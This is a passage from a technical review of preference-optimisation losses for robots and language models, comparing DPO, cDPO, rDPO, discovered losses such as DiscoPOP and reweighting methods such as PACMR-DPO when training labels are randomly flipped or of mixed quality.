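### Does a more flexible family overfit more?

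The 10% loss seems to hold up much better under heavy noise with g fixed than with g free, scoring 3,279 against 1,771 at 30% flips. That would be typical of overfitting, in which the more flexible family fits the search data more closely but fails on other data.

The figure of 3,279 may be unreliable, however, because the same loss scored almost the same at 20% flips (3,280 ± 83) as at 30% (3,279 ± 83). All the other one-stage searched losses dropped by at least 318 points between these two rates. The only other methods that dropped by less than 100 were R-DPO and KTO, which had little left to lose because their scores at 20% flips were already close to or below the original agent's. One of the two entries may be a copying error. If the 30% entry is wrong, the true score could be several hundred points lower, which would also weaken the evidence that a well-tuned CPO can nearly match the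 30% loss.

The results for the mixed-quality losses contradict the overfitting explanation. At 30% flips, the loss scored −3,967 with g fixed and 2,681 with g free, so the more flexible family transferred far better in this case.

That collapse may help with the puzzle about SFT terms in the CPO variants. The paper reports a low SFT coefficient α for flipped labels and a high one for mixed-quality data. If that is right, the mixed-quality variant should rely heavily on imitation and handle flipped labels about as well as CPO and SFT do, at around 2,000. Instead it does almost exactly as badly as SimPO, which has no SFT term and fell to −3,828. The 10% variant, which should have the weaker SFT term, does not collapse. These transfer results make it more likely that the paper's text swaps the two cases. However, the paper does not give the weight on the comparison term, and a large one could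 outweigh even a high α.

### A gain that appears without any noise

On clean data, the 30% loss scored 3,931, compared with 3,683 for SimPO and 3,528 for DPO. This data has no injected flips, so protection against flips can't explain the higher score. The search must have found something that is useful for this task in general.

Its advantage over DPO grows with the flip rate:

| | Clean | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
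|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% loss minus DPO | 403 | 752 | 1,205 | 1,898 |
| 10% loss minus DPO | 333 | 642 | 315 | 252 |

If the clean-data gain carried over unchanged, it would account for about a fifth of the 30% loss's advantage at 30% flips. This estimate is rough because a score near the target agent's 3,900 has little room to rise, which may hide a larger gain. The second row of the table is stronger evidence. The 10% loss has nearly the same gain on clean data, but its gain is no larger under heavy noise, so a general benefit to the task can't explain the 30% loss's results.

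The results for LPO, the one-line loss whose updates never stop, help separate the two effects. LPO scored 3,774 on clean data, which is not reliably below the 30% loss, but only 1,569 at 30% flips. Continuing to update on pairs that the agent already ranks correctly may therefore be enough for most of the clean-data gain. Alfano and colleagues explain that under SimPO and ORPO, the updates fade before the rejected trajectories have become improbable. Continued updates are not enough to protect against heavy noise, because LPO's comparison produces equally strong updates on flipped pairs.

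The two-stage losses with g free also point to a general benefit. One search used mixed-quality data and the other used 10% flips, but the results are nearly the same on every dataset:

| Data used in the search | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 3,736 | 3,202 | 3,488 | 2,992 | 2,253 |
| 10% flips | 3,701 | 3,178 | 3,490 | 2,886 | 2,074 |

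None of the differences between the rows exceeds its standard error. Both losses beat DPO in every case, usually by about 400 points, and neither does noticeably better on the kind of data it was searched on. The losses are therefore not specific to one type of corruption, though they may still be specific to the robot.

A search on clean data would have been the natural control. If a loss found that way did as well at 30% flips as the loss found at 30%, corrupting the search data would have made no difference. The paper describes learning a separate loss for each dataset, but its tables include no loss found on the clean one.

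An average can also hide serious failures in individual runs. Agents trained with the mixed-quality loss earned an average of 3,560 on clean data, with a standard error of 333. On mixed-quality data, the standard error was only 79. The clean-data figures would fit 24 agents earning about 3,900 and one earning about −4,500. The paper does not list results for individual agents, so this breakdown is a guess, but a standard error that large requires some very poor runs. A developer training a single model would care more about the risk of such a run than about the average.

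All of these tests keep the robot, the task and the two agents behind the trajectories the same, and change only the labels and the pairing of trajectories. The NeurIPS version doesn't report testing a loss found on the four-legged robot on Hopper, or the reverse, so it can't show whether the gain applies to preference learning in general or only to teaching one robot to avoid using one leg.

### A judge that makes more mistakes on close pairs

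Alfano and colleagues also tried a more realistic source of errors, which they call a bad judge. They raised the temperature of the Bradley-Terry judge, so that it mislabelled a pair more often when the two trajectories had similar rewards. They noticed no significant difference from uniform flips, so they did not report detailed results. They also don't report which losses or temperatures they tried.

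This agrees with the finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that the rate of errors matters more than their type. But the robot data is a weak test of this because the two types are nearly the same on it. In the clean dataset, every pair compares a trajectory worth about 1,700 with one worth about 3,900, so there are few close pairs. If the temperature is set so that the judge mislabels 20% of pairs with the average difference of 2,200, it mislabels 24% of pairs that differ by 1,800 and 16% of pairs that differ by 2,600, so the noise is almost uniform.

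The mixed-quality dataset does have close pairs, since half of its pairs compare two trajectories from the same agent. At the same temperature, a pair that differs by 200 gets the wrong label 47% of the time. But both trajectories in such a pair show the same gait, so the wrong label does little harm. A useful test would need trajectories from many agents between the original and the target, with differences spread evenly from zero to 2,200. Close pairs would then matter because they would compare agents at neighboring skill levels.

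The test also leaves out errors that depend on a visible feature. For example, a judge could always favour the robot that lifts its body higher, whatever the true reward.

### The shapes of the searched losses

The paper gives formulas and gradient plots for only two of these losses, the 30% loss and the mixed-quality loss, both with g free. Both have stronger gradients as a positive likelihood gap grows. At negative gaps, the 30% loss acts only through its SFT term, while the mixed-quality loss still has a strong gradient.

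The comparison term printed for the 30% loss, max(1.39d², 0.12d), fits this description only if the square applies to the positive part of the gap d. Taken literally, the term would hardly depend on which trajectory the judge preferred, because swapping the labels only changes the sign of d, which leaves d² unchanged. It would make the agent more certain of whatever ranking it already had. The published version has the same expression as the preprint.

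Even the corrected formula is only a guide to the shape. At a gap of 5, it gives a total gradient of about 15 for the chosen trajectory, but the paper's plot covers gaps up to 5 and its scale goes up to only about 4.

To compare these shapes with the hand-designed losses, suppose that 30% of labels are flipped and that the agent has learned to favour the better gait, so that the input is 2 for a correctly labelled pair and −2 for a flipped pair. The input is the margin for DPO, cDPO and rDPO but the likelihood gap for the searched losses, so the sizes of the pushes are not comparable between losses. We can instead compare how much of the push from correct labels is cancelled by the flipped ones, with seven correct labels for every three flipped ones.

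| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Share of the correct push cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 317% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.3 | −0.18 | 0.58 | no correct push left |
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | 0.87 | 1.63 | 80% |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| Mixed-quality loss | 7.3 | 4.7 | 27% |
| 30% loss | 5.6 | 0 | 0% |

At this point, DPO and cDPO move the agent back towards the worse gait. rDPO still makes progress, but slowly, because it is designed to reproduce the gradient that DPO would give on clean labels, and that gradient is already small. It preserves the strength of a preference, which has little value here because the agent only has to adopt the better gait. The linear loss makes steadier progress because it moves the agent towards the gait that most labels mark as better.

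The two searched losses go further and give more weight to labels that agree with the agent. This probably explains why the mixed-quality loss withstands flipped labels even though its search included none. The shape of the 10% loss might be less favourable, but the paper doesn't show it.

Some hand-designed losses have part of this shape. The loss by Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne also gives less weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts. But it gives less weight to a label that the model strongly agrees with too, whereas the 30% loss gives such a label more weight as the agreement grows.

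### When ignoring contradicted pairs helps

A label that contradicts the agent is evidence of a mistake by one of them. Let a be the share of pairs that the agent ranks correctly, and suppose that its errors are independent of the flips. The probability that a contradicted label is the wrong one is

aε / [aε + (1 − a)(1 − ε)].

| Pairs that the agent ranks correctly | Contradicted labels that are wrong, at 10% flips | At 30% flips |
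|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 70% | 21% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 79% |
| 99% | 92% | 98% |

When the agent and a label disagree, they are equally likely to be wrong if the agent is exactly as accurate as the labels. At 30% flips, most of the labels the agent contradicts are wrong once its accuracy passes 70%. At 10% flips, its accuracy has to pass 90%, and until then ignoring contradicted pairs mostly discards correct labels. A search at 10% flips is therefore less likely to favour a loss that ignores these pairs, which could explain why the loss found at 10% doesn't protect against higher flip rates.

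The 30% loss still works well at 10% flips, probably because an agent that learns to tell the two gaits apart becomes accurate on nearly every pair at once. On a task with easy and hard pairs, the agent could stay wrong about many of the hard ones. Only the SFT term would then act on their correct labels, and it can raise the probability of the chosen outputs but can't lower that of the rejected ones.

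The independence assumption can also fail. If the agent memorises a flipped label, the gap for that pair becomes positive, as it would for a correct label. The gradient of the 30% loss on that pair then grows as the agent learns the wrong label more firmly. The loss therefore protects against flipped labels only if the agent learns the general pattern before it memorises individual pairs, which is likely in a dataset with two distinct gaits.

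Systematic bias would be even more dangerous. In the earlier example of annotators who favour short answers, 65% of the labels were wrong in one group of pairs. Imitation would first move the model towards the short answers. The comparison term would then ignore the 35% of labels that are correct and keep training on the rest. Under DPO, the correct labels would stop the margin at −0.62, but under the 30% loss it would keep moving towards the wrong order. Alfano and colleagues did not test this case, but the prediction follows from the shape of the loss.

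The training procedure also matters. Each update used a batch of two pairs and capped the gradient's size at 1.3, which limited how much the agent could change. At 30% flips, 42% of batches contain one correct and one flipped pair. Under the linear loss the two largely cancel, but under the 30% loss the correct pair outweighs the flipped one once the agent has learned the better gait. If the cap often takes effect, the loss's growing gradient mainly affects which pair dominates a batch, not how large the steps are. Without the cap, the same loss could be unstable.

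The search also optimised each loss only over the inputs that occurred during training. For the four-legged robot, these log-probabilities stayed between about −14 and −8, and Alfano and colleagues note that the losses are less regular outside this range. No agent in the search had trained outside it, so the search had never penalised a loss for behaving badly there.

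## Searched losses and learned weights on language models

The robot's log-probabilities that shaped the losses of Alfano and colleagues ranged from −14 to −8. Language models produce log-probabilities far outside this range. The log-probability of a written answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of one half, the answer has a log-probability of −139, which is below the range. Dividing by the length gives −0.69 per token, which is above it.

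### The robot losses on language models

When the search could change g, the function that sets how strongly a pair counts at each reward difference, the losses it found did poorly. With g fixed at log σ, the search found losses that behaved like CPO, an existing method.

The first result is expected from the formulas. These losses are variations of CPO, built from logarithms and one logistic function. A logarithm behaves the same way at a value of −139 as at −10, and the logistic function limits each pair's influence on training, however large its likelihood gap. The losses transfer safely, but people had already derived the underlying method by hand.

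For the losses with g free, Alfano and colleagues suspect two causes. One is the range of log-probabilities. On the robot, two trajectories could differ by about 6 at most, but two long answers can easily differ by 50. In the simplified formula for the loss found on mixed-quality data, the comparison part pushes with a strength of about 32 at a gap of 5 and about 2,700 at a gap of 50. The SFT term pushes with 0.82 at both gaps, so its share of the update almost disappears at the larger one. Language-model training usually caps the size of each update, which prevents an explosion but doesn't restore the balance between pairs. In a batch of 64, the size used in these experiments, one pair with a gap of 50 would outweigh 63 pairs with a gap of 5.

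The searched networks may be worse than the simplified formulas because their building blocks include e^x. With a coefficient of 0.001, this unit would add only 0.4 to the score at a gap of 6, but about 5 × 10¹⁸ at a gap of 50.

The other suspected cause is overfitting to the robot task. Large updates on pairs that the agent already ranked correctly helped one robot switch gaits, but on a language model they may move probability to text that nobody has judged.

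The two causes have different remedies. If the range is the cause, rescaling a language model's log-probabilities to fit the robot's range should help, and so should searching over a wider range. If the losses have overfitted to the task, rescaling won't help much, and the search would have to score each candidate loss on several tasks.

### TA-MPO

Alfano and colleagues had more success on language models with TA-MPO, their hand-designed loss. "TA" stands for temporally aware. In outline, it maximises

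a(t) log π(chosen) + b(t) log σ(β[ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected)] − γ).

Here t is the share of training completed, and ℓ is an output's log-probability divided by its length. The first part is the SFT term, and the second is SimPO's comparison, with γ as its target margin. The researchers tried three schedules for shifting emphasis from the first part to the second.

The idea came from searches in which the loss could depend on training progress. Alfano and colleagues allowed this by giving each network a second input, its ordinary input multiplied by the share of training passes completed. In the 2024 experiments, the four-legged robot scored 3,903 on clean data with a changing loss and 3,473 with a searched loss that stayed constant. On mixed-quality data, the constant loss scored higher, at 3,485 compared with 3,251, although its score has a standard error of 163. A loss that changes during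 training therefore doesn't always give better results, even when a search chooses how it changes.

The language models were tested on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests on which a judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In three settings, TA-MPO won 35.4, 39.4 and 41.6% of the comparisons, and DPO won 30.7, 37.9 and 32.8%. With 805 requests, the difference between two win rates has a sampling error of about 2.4 percentage points, so TA-MPO's lead is clear in the third setting (8.8 points), borderline in the first (4.7) and could be chance in the second (1.5).

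None of the three datasets had injected flips, so the results concern general quality. TA-MPO may simply be a better loss for ordinary preference data. Its robot results also suggest this, since they were strong at 10% flips but not at 30%.

### What the 2024 version claimed

*Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, the first version of the paper, gave a much more optimistic view of moving a loss from robots to language models. According to its abstract, the searched losses beat ORPO when fine-tuning language models on mixed-quality data. The evidence came from one loss, found on the four-legged robot's mixed-quality dataset with g fixed at log σ.

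Alfano and colleagues first tried this loss on Hopper, the one-legged robot. On Hopper's mixed-quality data it scored 1,735 ± 39, well above ORPO (975) and the loss found by searching on that same dataset (1,099). This is good evidence that a searched loss can work on a second robot. It also means that the search on Hopper missed a much better loss in its own family, so when a searched loss performs badly, the cause may be an inadequate search.

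The language model experiment used dpo-mix-7k, a public preference dataset, with half of its answers replaced at random by answers from Gemma-2B, a small model that usually writes worse ones. The larger Gemma-7B was then trained on this modified dataset.

| | ORPO | Searched loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in ranking test pairs | 57% | 62% |
| Win rate in a direct comparison on AlpacaEval | 47% | 53% |

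The second row is very little evidence of a difference. With 805 requests, a 53% win rate is less than two standard errors above 50%, and a different training run might have reversed the result.

The dataset may also contain many wrong labels, because the 2024 description doesn't mention ranking the pairs again after answers were replaced at random. Random replacement leaves a quarter of the pairs with a weak chosen answer and an original rejected one. If the old labels were kept, most of the labels in that quarter became wrong. In another quarter, both answers are new, so the old label would be right only about half the time. Up to 37% of the labels could then be wrong, and the experiment would have tested flipped labels as much as mixed quality. The accuracy figures would also be hard to interpret if the test pairs weren't ranked again.

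Alfano and colleagues later widened the comparison on robots, let g vary in the search, and replaced the searched loss with TA-MPO as their main result on language models. They also found that the search repeatedly arrives at CPO within the family that includes the 2024 loss. This probably explains that loss's earlier success, since its lead over ORPO may have been CPO's lead over ORPO. Training used the default settings of a public fine-tuning recipe, and other settings for ORPO might have closed the gap.

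In the later robot tests, a loss of the same kind collapsed when 30% of the labels were flipped. The formula may not be identical, since its score on mixed-quality data also differs between the versions (3,485 and 3,153). Even so, a good result on mixed-quality language data would be little evidence of how well a loss handles flipped labels.

### DiscoPOP outside its search

Lu and colleagues searched directly on a language model, so their losses did not have to transfer from robots. They then retrained models on other tasks using the losses they had found. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each model's answers either with its own or with those of the model before preference training. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's tendency to favour longer answers. For the summarisation task, TL;DR, the models learned from a tenth of a dataset of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries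 of 694 other posts with the summaries that people had preferred.

| Loss | AlpacaEval against GPT-4 | Same, length-controlled | Against the starting model, length-controlled | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, trained by Hugging Face | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | not listed |
| DiscoPOP | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 65.18 ± 0.32 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
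| PADLL | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 64.14 ± 0.28 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| DBAQL | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 54.40 ± 0.38 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |

(All figures are win rates in percent, with standard errors.)

DiscoPOP beats the researchers' own DPO model in all three AlpacaEval columns. In the third, it leads by 1.84 points, more than four times the standard error. But the standard errors only cover variation from the choice of requests, and other things affect the scores too. The researchers' DPO model and the one from Hugging Face use the same recipe, yet they differ by 3.46 points in that column, nearly twice DiscoPOP's lead. In the second column, DiscoPOP is 0.05 points ahead of the Hugging Face model. On summaries, DiscoPOP is level with DPO.

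DBAQL, which had the highest search score, ranked below DPO in every column. Before the length correction, four of the seven searched losses that the paper lists also won fewer comparisons against GPT-4 than DPO did. The search score therefore predicted results elsewhere poorly, even though the search and AlpacaEval both used GPT-4 as the judge and both concerned conversation. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP for its results on these later tasks, so those results somewhat overestimate how well it would do on a new task.

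The third task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. The model was GPT-2, a small, early language model, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. For β between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. At extreme values of β, it failed on inputs that had not appeared during the search, as the robot losses had. At β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and training produced invalid numbers, which Lu and colleagues suggest that capping the gradient might prevent.

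None of these tasks had injected flips, but the formulas allow a rough prediction. Suppose that every pair is equally hard, careful annotators would agree on all of them, and a fixed share of labels is then flipped. Each loss stops moving at the margin where correct and flipped labels push equally hard:

| Flip rate | DPO | DiscoPOP | PADLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | 1.57 | 2.08 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.78 | 1.10 |

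At a flip rate of 20%, DiscoPOP should behave almost like DPO. PADLL should be more robust, because it halves the gradient from any label that conflicts with the model's current preference. But this halving also makes PADLL overstate the majority's preference when annotators really disagree. If careful annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, their labels look exactly like unanimous labels with 40% flips, and PADLL again goes to a margin of 1.10, which corresponds to a split of 75 to 25. The calculation also ignores memorisation, which may do more harm than the effect of flipped labels on the average gradient.

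### Learning a weight for each pair

PACMR-DPO, the method in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, keeps the DPO loss and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. It learns these weights during training, on the same noisy data, so unlike a loss found by searching on robot tasks or chat benchmarks, they don't have to work in another setting.

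A small network sets each pair's weight using the margin z and the sum of the two outputs' implied rewards, which reflects how good the pair is overall. It returns two numbers, a and b, and the weight is σ(az + b). If a is positive, a label counts for more when the model agrees with it.

Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The network assigns weights to a batch of pairs, and the language model takes a trial step on the weighted DPO loss.
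2. The updated model judges other pairs from the same dataset, ignoring their labels. Where it gives one answer at least a 60% chance of being the better one, that answer becomes a temporary label.
3. The model judges these pairs again with a reworded prompt, which has been through Chinese and back into English. The outer loss is high if the model now gives the temporary label a low probability.
4. The weight network changes so as to reduce the outer loss, and the language model takes its real step with the new weights.

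The fourth step requires knowing which training pairs helped. An exact calculation would trace the outer loss back through the trial step, which takes too much memory for a large model. PACMR-DPO instead shifts the model's trainable parameters slightly in the direction that raises the outer loss, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares each training pair's loss at the two points. If a pair's loss rises and falls with the outer loss, fitting that pair also makes the model more consistent, so its weight should go up. The comparison needs only two extra evaluations of the batch. The method also uses LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters.

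The outer loss rewards confidence as well as consistency. Suppose the model gives answer A an 80% chance under both wordings. It is perfectly consistent, but the outer loss is still −log 0.8, or 0.22, and would fall to 0.05 if the probability rose to 95%. The weight network can therefore lower the loss by giving more weight to pairs that make the model more confident in its existing predictions. This is close to the strategy that the robot search found at 30% flips, and it carries the same risk when the model's initial predictions come from biased labels.

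The experiments used Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on TL;DR and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, with 20, 30 or 40% of the labels flipped at random. Each method trained for one pass over the data. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 test prompts with those of a plain DPO model. The win-score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means a tie with DPO. On TL;DR at 20% flips, for example, PACMR-DPO won 62% of comparisons and lost 14%, for a score of 1.48.

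| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Fixed weight σ(z) | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| Learned weights, clean labels in the outer loop | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.23 |
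| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

cDPO lost to plain DPO in all six settings, while rDPO won in all six. This fits the mathematics, since cDPO repeats a smoothing that random flips have already applied, and a single pass over the data leaves little opportunity for the memorisation that it guards against.

PACMR-DPO scores higher than rDPO in all six settings, clearly in five of them and by 0.02 on HH at 40% flips. Its advantage over Dr. DPO is less certain. With 800 prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 0.035, and only two of the six leads, on TL;DR at 40% flips and on HH at 30%, are well beyond that. The 60% confidence threshold was also chosen by comparing these same scores. With a 70% threshold, PACMR-DPO would have scored 1.34 on TL;DR at 20% flips, below Dr. DPO.

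The most informative row is the one for the fixed weight, where each pair gets the weight σ(z) instead of a learned one. Averaged over the six settings, this formula achieves about 89% of PACMR-DPO's improvement over DPO. If the weight is held constant when calculating the gradient, each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(z)σ(−z), the same factor as in the symmetric sigmoid loss. A loss long known from work on classification would then account for most of the gain, and it needs no search or flip rate.

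The choice of signal for the outer loop also mattered surprisingly little. The version that used clean preference labels did slightly worse on average than the one that used reworded prompts. The paper suggests that a small clean set may not represent the full data. Another possibility is that the general shape of the weighting accounts for most of the benefit, and the outer loop only adjusts it.

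The learned weights separate flipped from unflipped pairs, at least at lower noise. On TL;DR at 20% flips, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, so flipped pairs made up about 10% of the total weight. On HH at 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so flipped pairs still made up 39%. PACMR-DPO still beat DPO there with a score of 1.24, so most of that gain probably didn't come from recognising flipped pairs. It could come from changing how strongly the model trains on easy and difficult pairs, which might also help on clean labels. A run without injected flips would test this, but the reported comparisons start at 20% flips.

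At the same flip rate, the weight functions learned on TL;DR and HH have similar shapes. According to the paper, this suggests they may capture something general about reliable pairs. The evidence would be stronger if a function learned on one dataset and then frozen also worked on the other, but in these experiments each run learned its own weights from the data it was then evaluated on.

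## Language models trained on randomly flipped labels

In the PACMR-DPO experiments, rDPO did better than plain DPO at every flip rate, and cDPO did worse. The 2024 paper that introduced rDPO reported the same order. Most later comparisons also found this order, but the size of the differences varied. By 2026, several newer methods outperformed both rDPO and cDPO on the type of noise that rDPO was derived for.

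### The original tests of rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to finish film reviews in a positive tone. The model received the first 20 tokens of a review and wrote four continuations, which make six pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, a number between 0 and 1. The researchers dropped every pair whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 of the rest for training, and flipped each label with probability 0.4.

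After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. rDPO reached its final score by step 200, while DPO dropped from 0.93 to 0.72 between steps 200 and 400 before recovering. The standard deviations suggest that nearly every review was clearly positive or clearly negative. DPO's was 0.32, which is the value expected if its average of 0.88 came only from zeros and ones. So about 12% of DPO's reviews were negative, 17% of cDPO's and almost none of rDPO's.

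If the rewards in the training pairs were also close to 0 or 1, nearly every pair left after filtering contained one positive and one negative review. The model then had one distinction to learn, much like the robot with its two gaits. At a flip rate of 40%, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, which is probably enough to learn that distinction.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried the older two-stage method, which uses a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. The plain version scored 0.78, the version with cDPO's smoothing 0.87, and the version with rDPO's correction 0.94. Smoothing helped the reward model even though it had hurt DPO. A possible reason is that smoothing mainly weakens the learned preference, which may matter less when a second stage of training maximizes reward.

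Their other test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with no flips added. They measured how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against the answers marked as chosen. With Llama-2-7b, the improvement was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. With GPT-2 Large, it was 24.3% for rDPO, 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for cDPO. The true error rate was unknown, so the researchers tried rDPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on test pairs. They used the same value for cDPO without tuning it separately. The results have no error bars.

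### Newer comparisons

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on 26,874 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which the chosen answer is the safer one. They flipped up to 30% of the labels and made one pass over the data. For each of 2,989 test prompts, GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the model's answer was safer than the dataset's chosen answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the model won.

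| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.23 | 45.27 | 46.54 | 57.41 | 59.92 |
| 10% | 45.07 | 44.43 | 46.30 | 56.57 | 58.18 |
| 20% | 43.16 | 43.86 | 44.10 | 54.81 | 56.51 |
| 30% | 41.82 | 42.72 | 42.96 | 52.93 | 55.14 |

rDPO is ahead of cDPO in every row and cDPO is ahead of DPO in three of the four, but these gaps are tiny. The difference between two win rates has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and the paper reports a single score per setting with no spread across seeds. The pretrained model already scored 40.18, so none of these three losses taught it much.

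CompassDPO and Dr. DPO are far ahead, and most of their lead exists without the added flips. CompassDPO beats DPO by 15.7 points at a flip rate of zero and by 13.3 points at 30%. Over that range CompassDPO loses 4.8 points and DPO loses 2.4, but CompassDPO keeps about three quarters of its gain over the pretrained model, while DPO keeps about 40%. Liu and colleagues describe CompassDPO's decline under noise as more graceful, which fits the share of the gain kept better than the points lost.

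Luo and colleagues ran the more careful comparison, with three seeds for each setting. They introduced a method called RW-DPO and tested it on the benchmark that Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, had built two months earlier for a competing method, using the same training recipe and evaluation code. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the data 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, and β was 0.01. A reward model compared answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on clean labels, so a score of 50 means as good as clean-label DPO. cDPO and rDPO both received the true flip rate. These are the win rates after two passes over the data, with standard deviations across seeds:

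| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 ± 1.1 | not run | not run | 53.8 ± 0.5 | 52.8 ± 0.2 |
| 10% | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 43.9 ± 0.9 | 49.4 ± 0.6 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 53.4 ± 1.2 |
| 20% | 41.7 ± 1.8 | 36.6 ± 0.8 | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | 53.7 ± 1.1 |
| 30% | 34.5 ± 0.2 | 29.9 ± 0.6 | 40.0 ± 1.3 | 54.0 ± 1.8 | 55.1 ± 2.9 |

(With a flip rate of zero, cDPO and rDPO are the same as DPO.)

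When labels are randomly flipped, rDPO recovers 3.5 to 5.5 of the points that DPO loses, while cDPO loses even more than DPO. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO do not decline.

*RE-PO*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, claims win rates on AlpacaEval 2 up to 7.0 percentage points higher than those of standard methods. The experiment tested DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO with and without the paper's reweighting, on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so this result doesn't show whether cDPO or rDPO performs better.

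### Where the order of cDPO and rDPO reverses

rDPO did better than cDPO whenever researchers flipped labels at random and compared the models' outputs by win rate or reward. cDPO did better under other measures and on data without added flips.

The sharpest reversal is within the experiment by Luo and colleagues, where the order of the losses by accuracy, the share of clean test pairs that the model ranks correctly, was the opposite of their order by win rate. Averaged over the three flip rates after two passes, accuracy was 66.2% for cDPO, 65.2% for DPO and 64.6% for rDPO. With 30% of labels flipped, cDPO had an accuracy of 66.9%, about the same as DPO on clean labels (66.7%), but cDPO's win rate was only 29.9%.

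The mathematics of the losses can explain both results. Uniform flips and smoothing shrink the preference a model learns but don't change its direction. Accuracy depends only on the direction, while the win rate also depends on how far training moves the model. Moving further helps in this benchmark, where a second pass over clean labels raised DPO's win rate from 37.8 to 50.0.

cDPO may therefore be losing mainly because it stops too early. Luo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each used one value of β for all methods, although β affects where training stops. In the earlier example, where 90% of careful annotators prefer one output and 20% of labels are flipped, cDPO settles at a margin of 0.59 instead of 2.20. The margin is β times a difference in log-probabilities, so dividing β by 3.7 would give cDPO the same difference as DPO on clean labels. A comparison that tuned β and the length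 of training for each method could well narrow the gap.

The number of training passes also matters. After one pass at 30% flips, the win rates were nearly tied at 26.8 for rDPO, 26.4 for DPO and 25.7 for cDPO. While all margins are near zero, the three losses differ only in the size of their updates. At ε = 0.3, the gradient weight on every pair is 1.25 for rDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 0.2 for cDPO, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor like this.

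Once the margins grow, the losses weight pairs differently. A label that the model contradicts at a margin of −0.5 gets 1.2 times as much weight under rDPO as one it agrees with at 0.5, 1.6 times as much under DPO and 4.2 times as much under cDPO. As the model improves, a larger share of the labels it contradicts are flipped, so of the three losses, cDPO gives wrong labels the most influence relative to correct ones.

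Cho and colleagues tested three models trained on data without added flips on seven benchmarks. cDPO scored higher than the baseline they call rDPO in seven of the 21 cases, four of them with Phi-2, but most of those seven gaps are small. The baseline may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' method, because the paper's list of baselines credits it to Park and colleagues, whose R-DPO penalises length.

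The choice of safety classifier can also reverse which loss looks safer. On Pythia-2.8B without added flips, one of the two classifiers used by Liu and colleagues labelled 16.9% of cDPO's answers and 23.4% of rDPO's unsafe. The other labelled 60.3% of cDPO's and 57.8% of rDPO's unsafe. Given this much disagreement, a gap of a few points between two losses is weak evidence that one is safer.

### Estimating which pairs are wrong

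cDPO and rDPO shift the gradient weight of every pair by the same constant, so neither can trust one pair more than another. The newer methods estimate, during training, how likely each label is to be wrong and adjust the pair's influence accordingly. They rely on the same clue as PACMR-DPO's learned weights, which is whether the model agrees with the label.

*RE-PO* does this with expectation-maximisation, an old statistical technique. It alternates between using the current model to estimate whether each label is correct and refitting the model to those estimates. Each annotator k has a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the true preference.

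Take a pair with a margin of −2 under its label, from an annotator with a reliability of 0.8. The model gives the chosen output a σ(−2) = 0.119 chance of really being the preferred one. The label could have come about in two ways:

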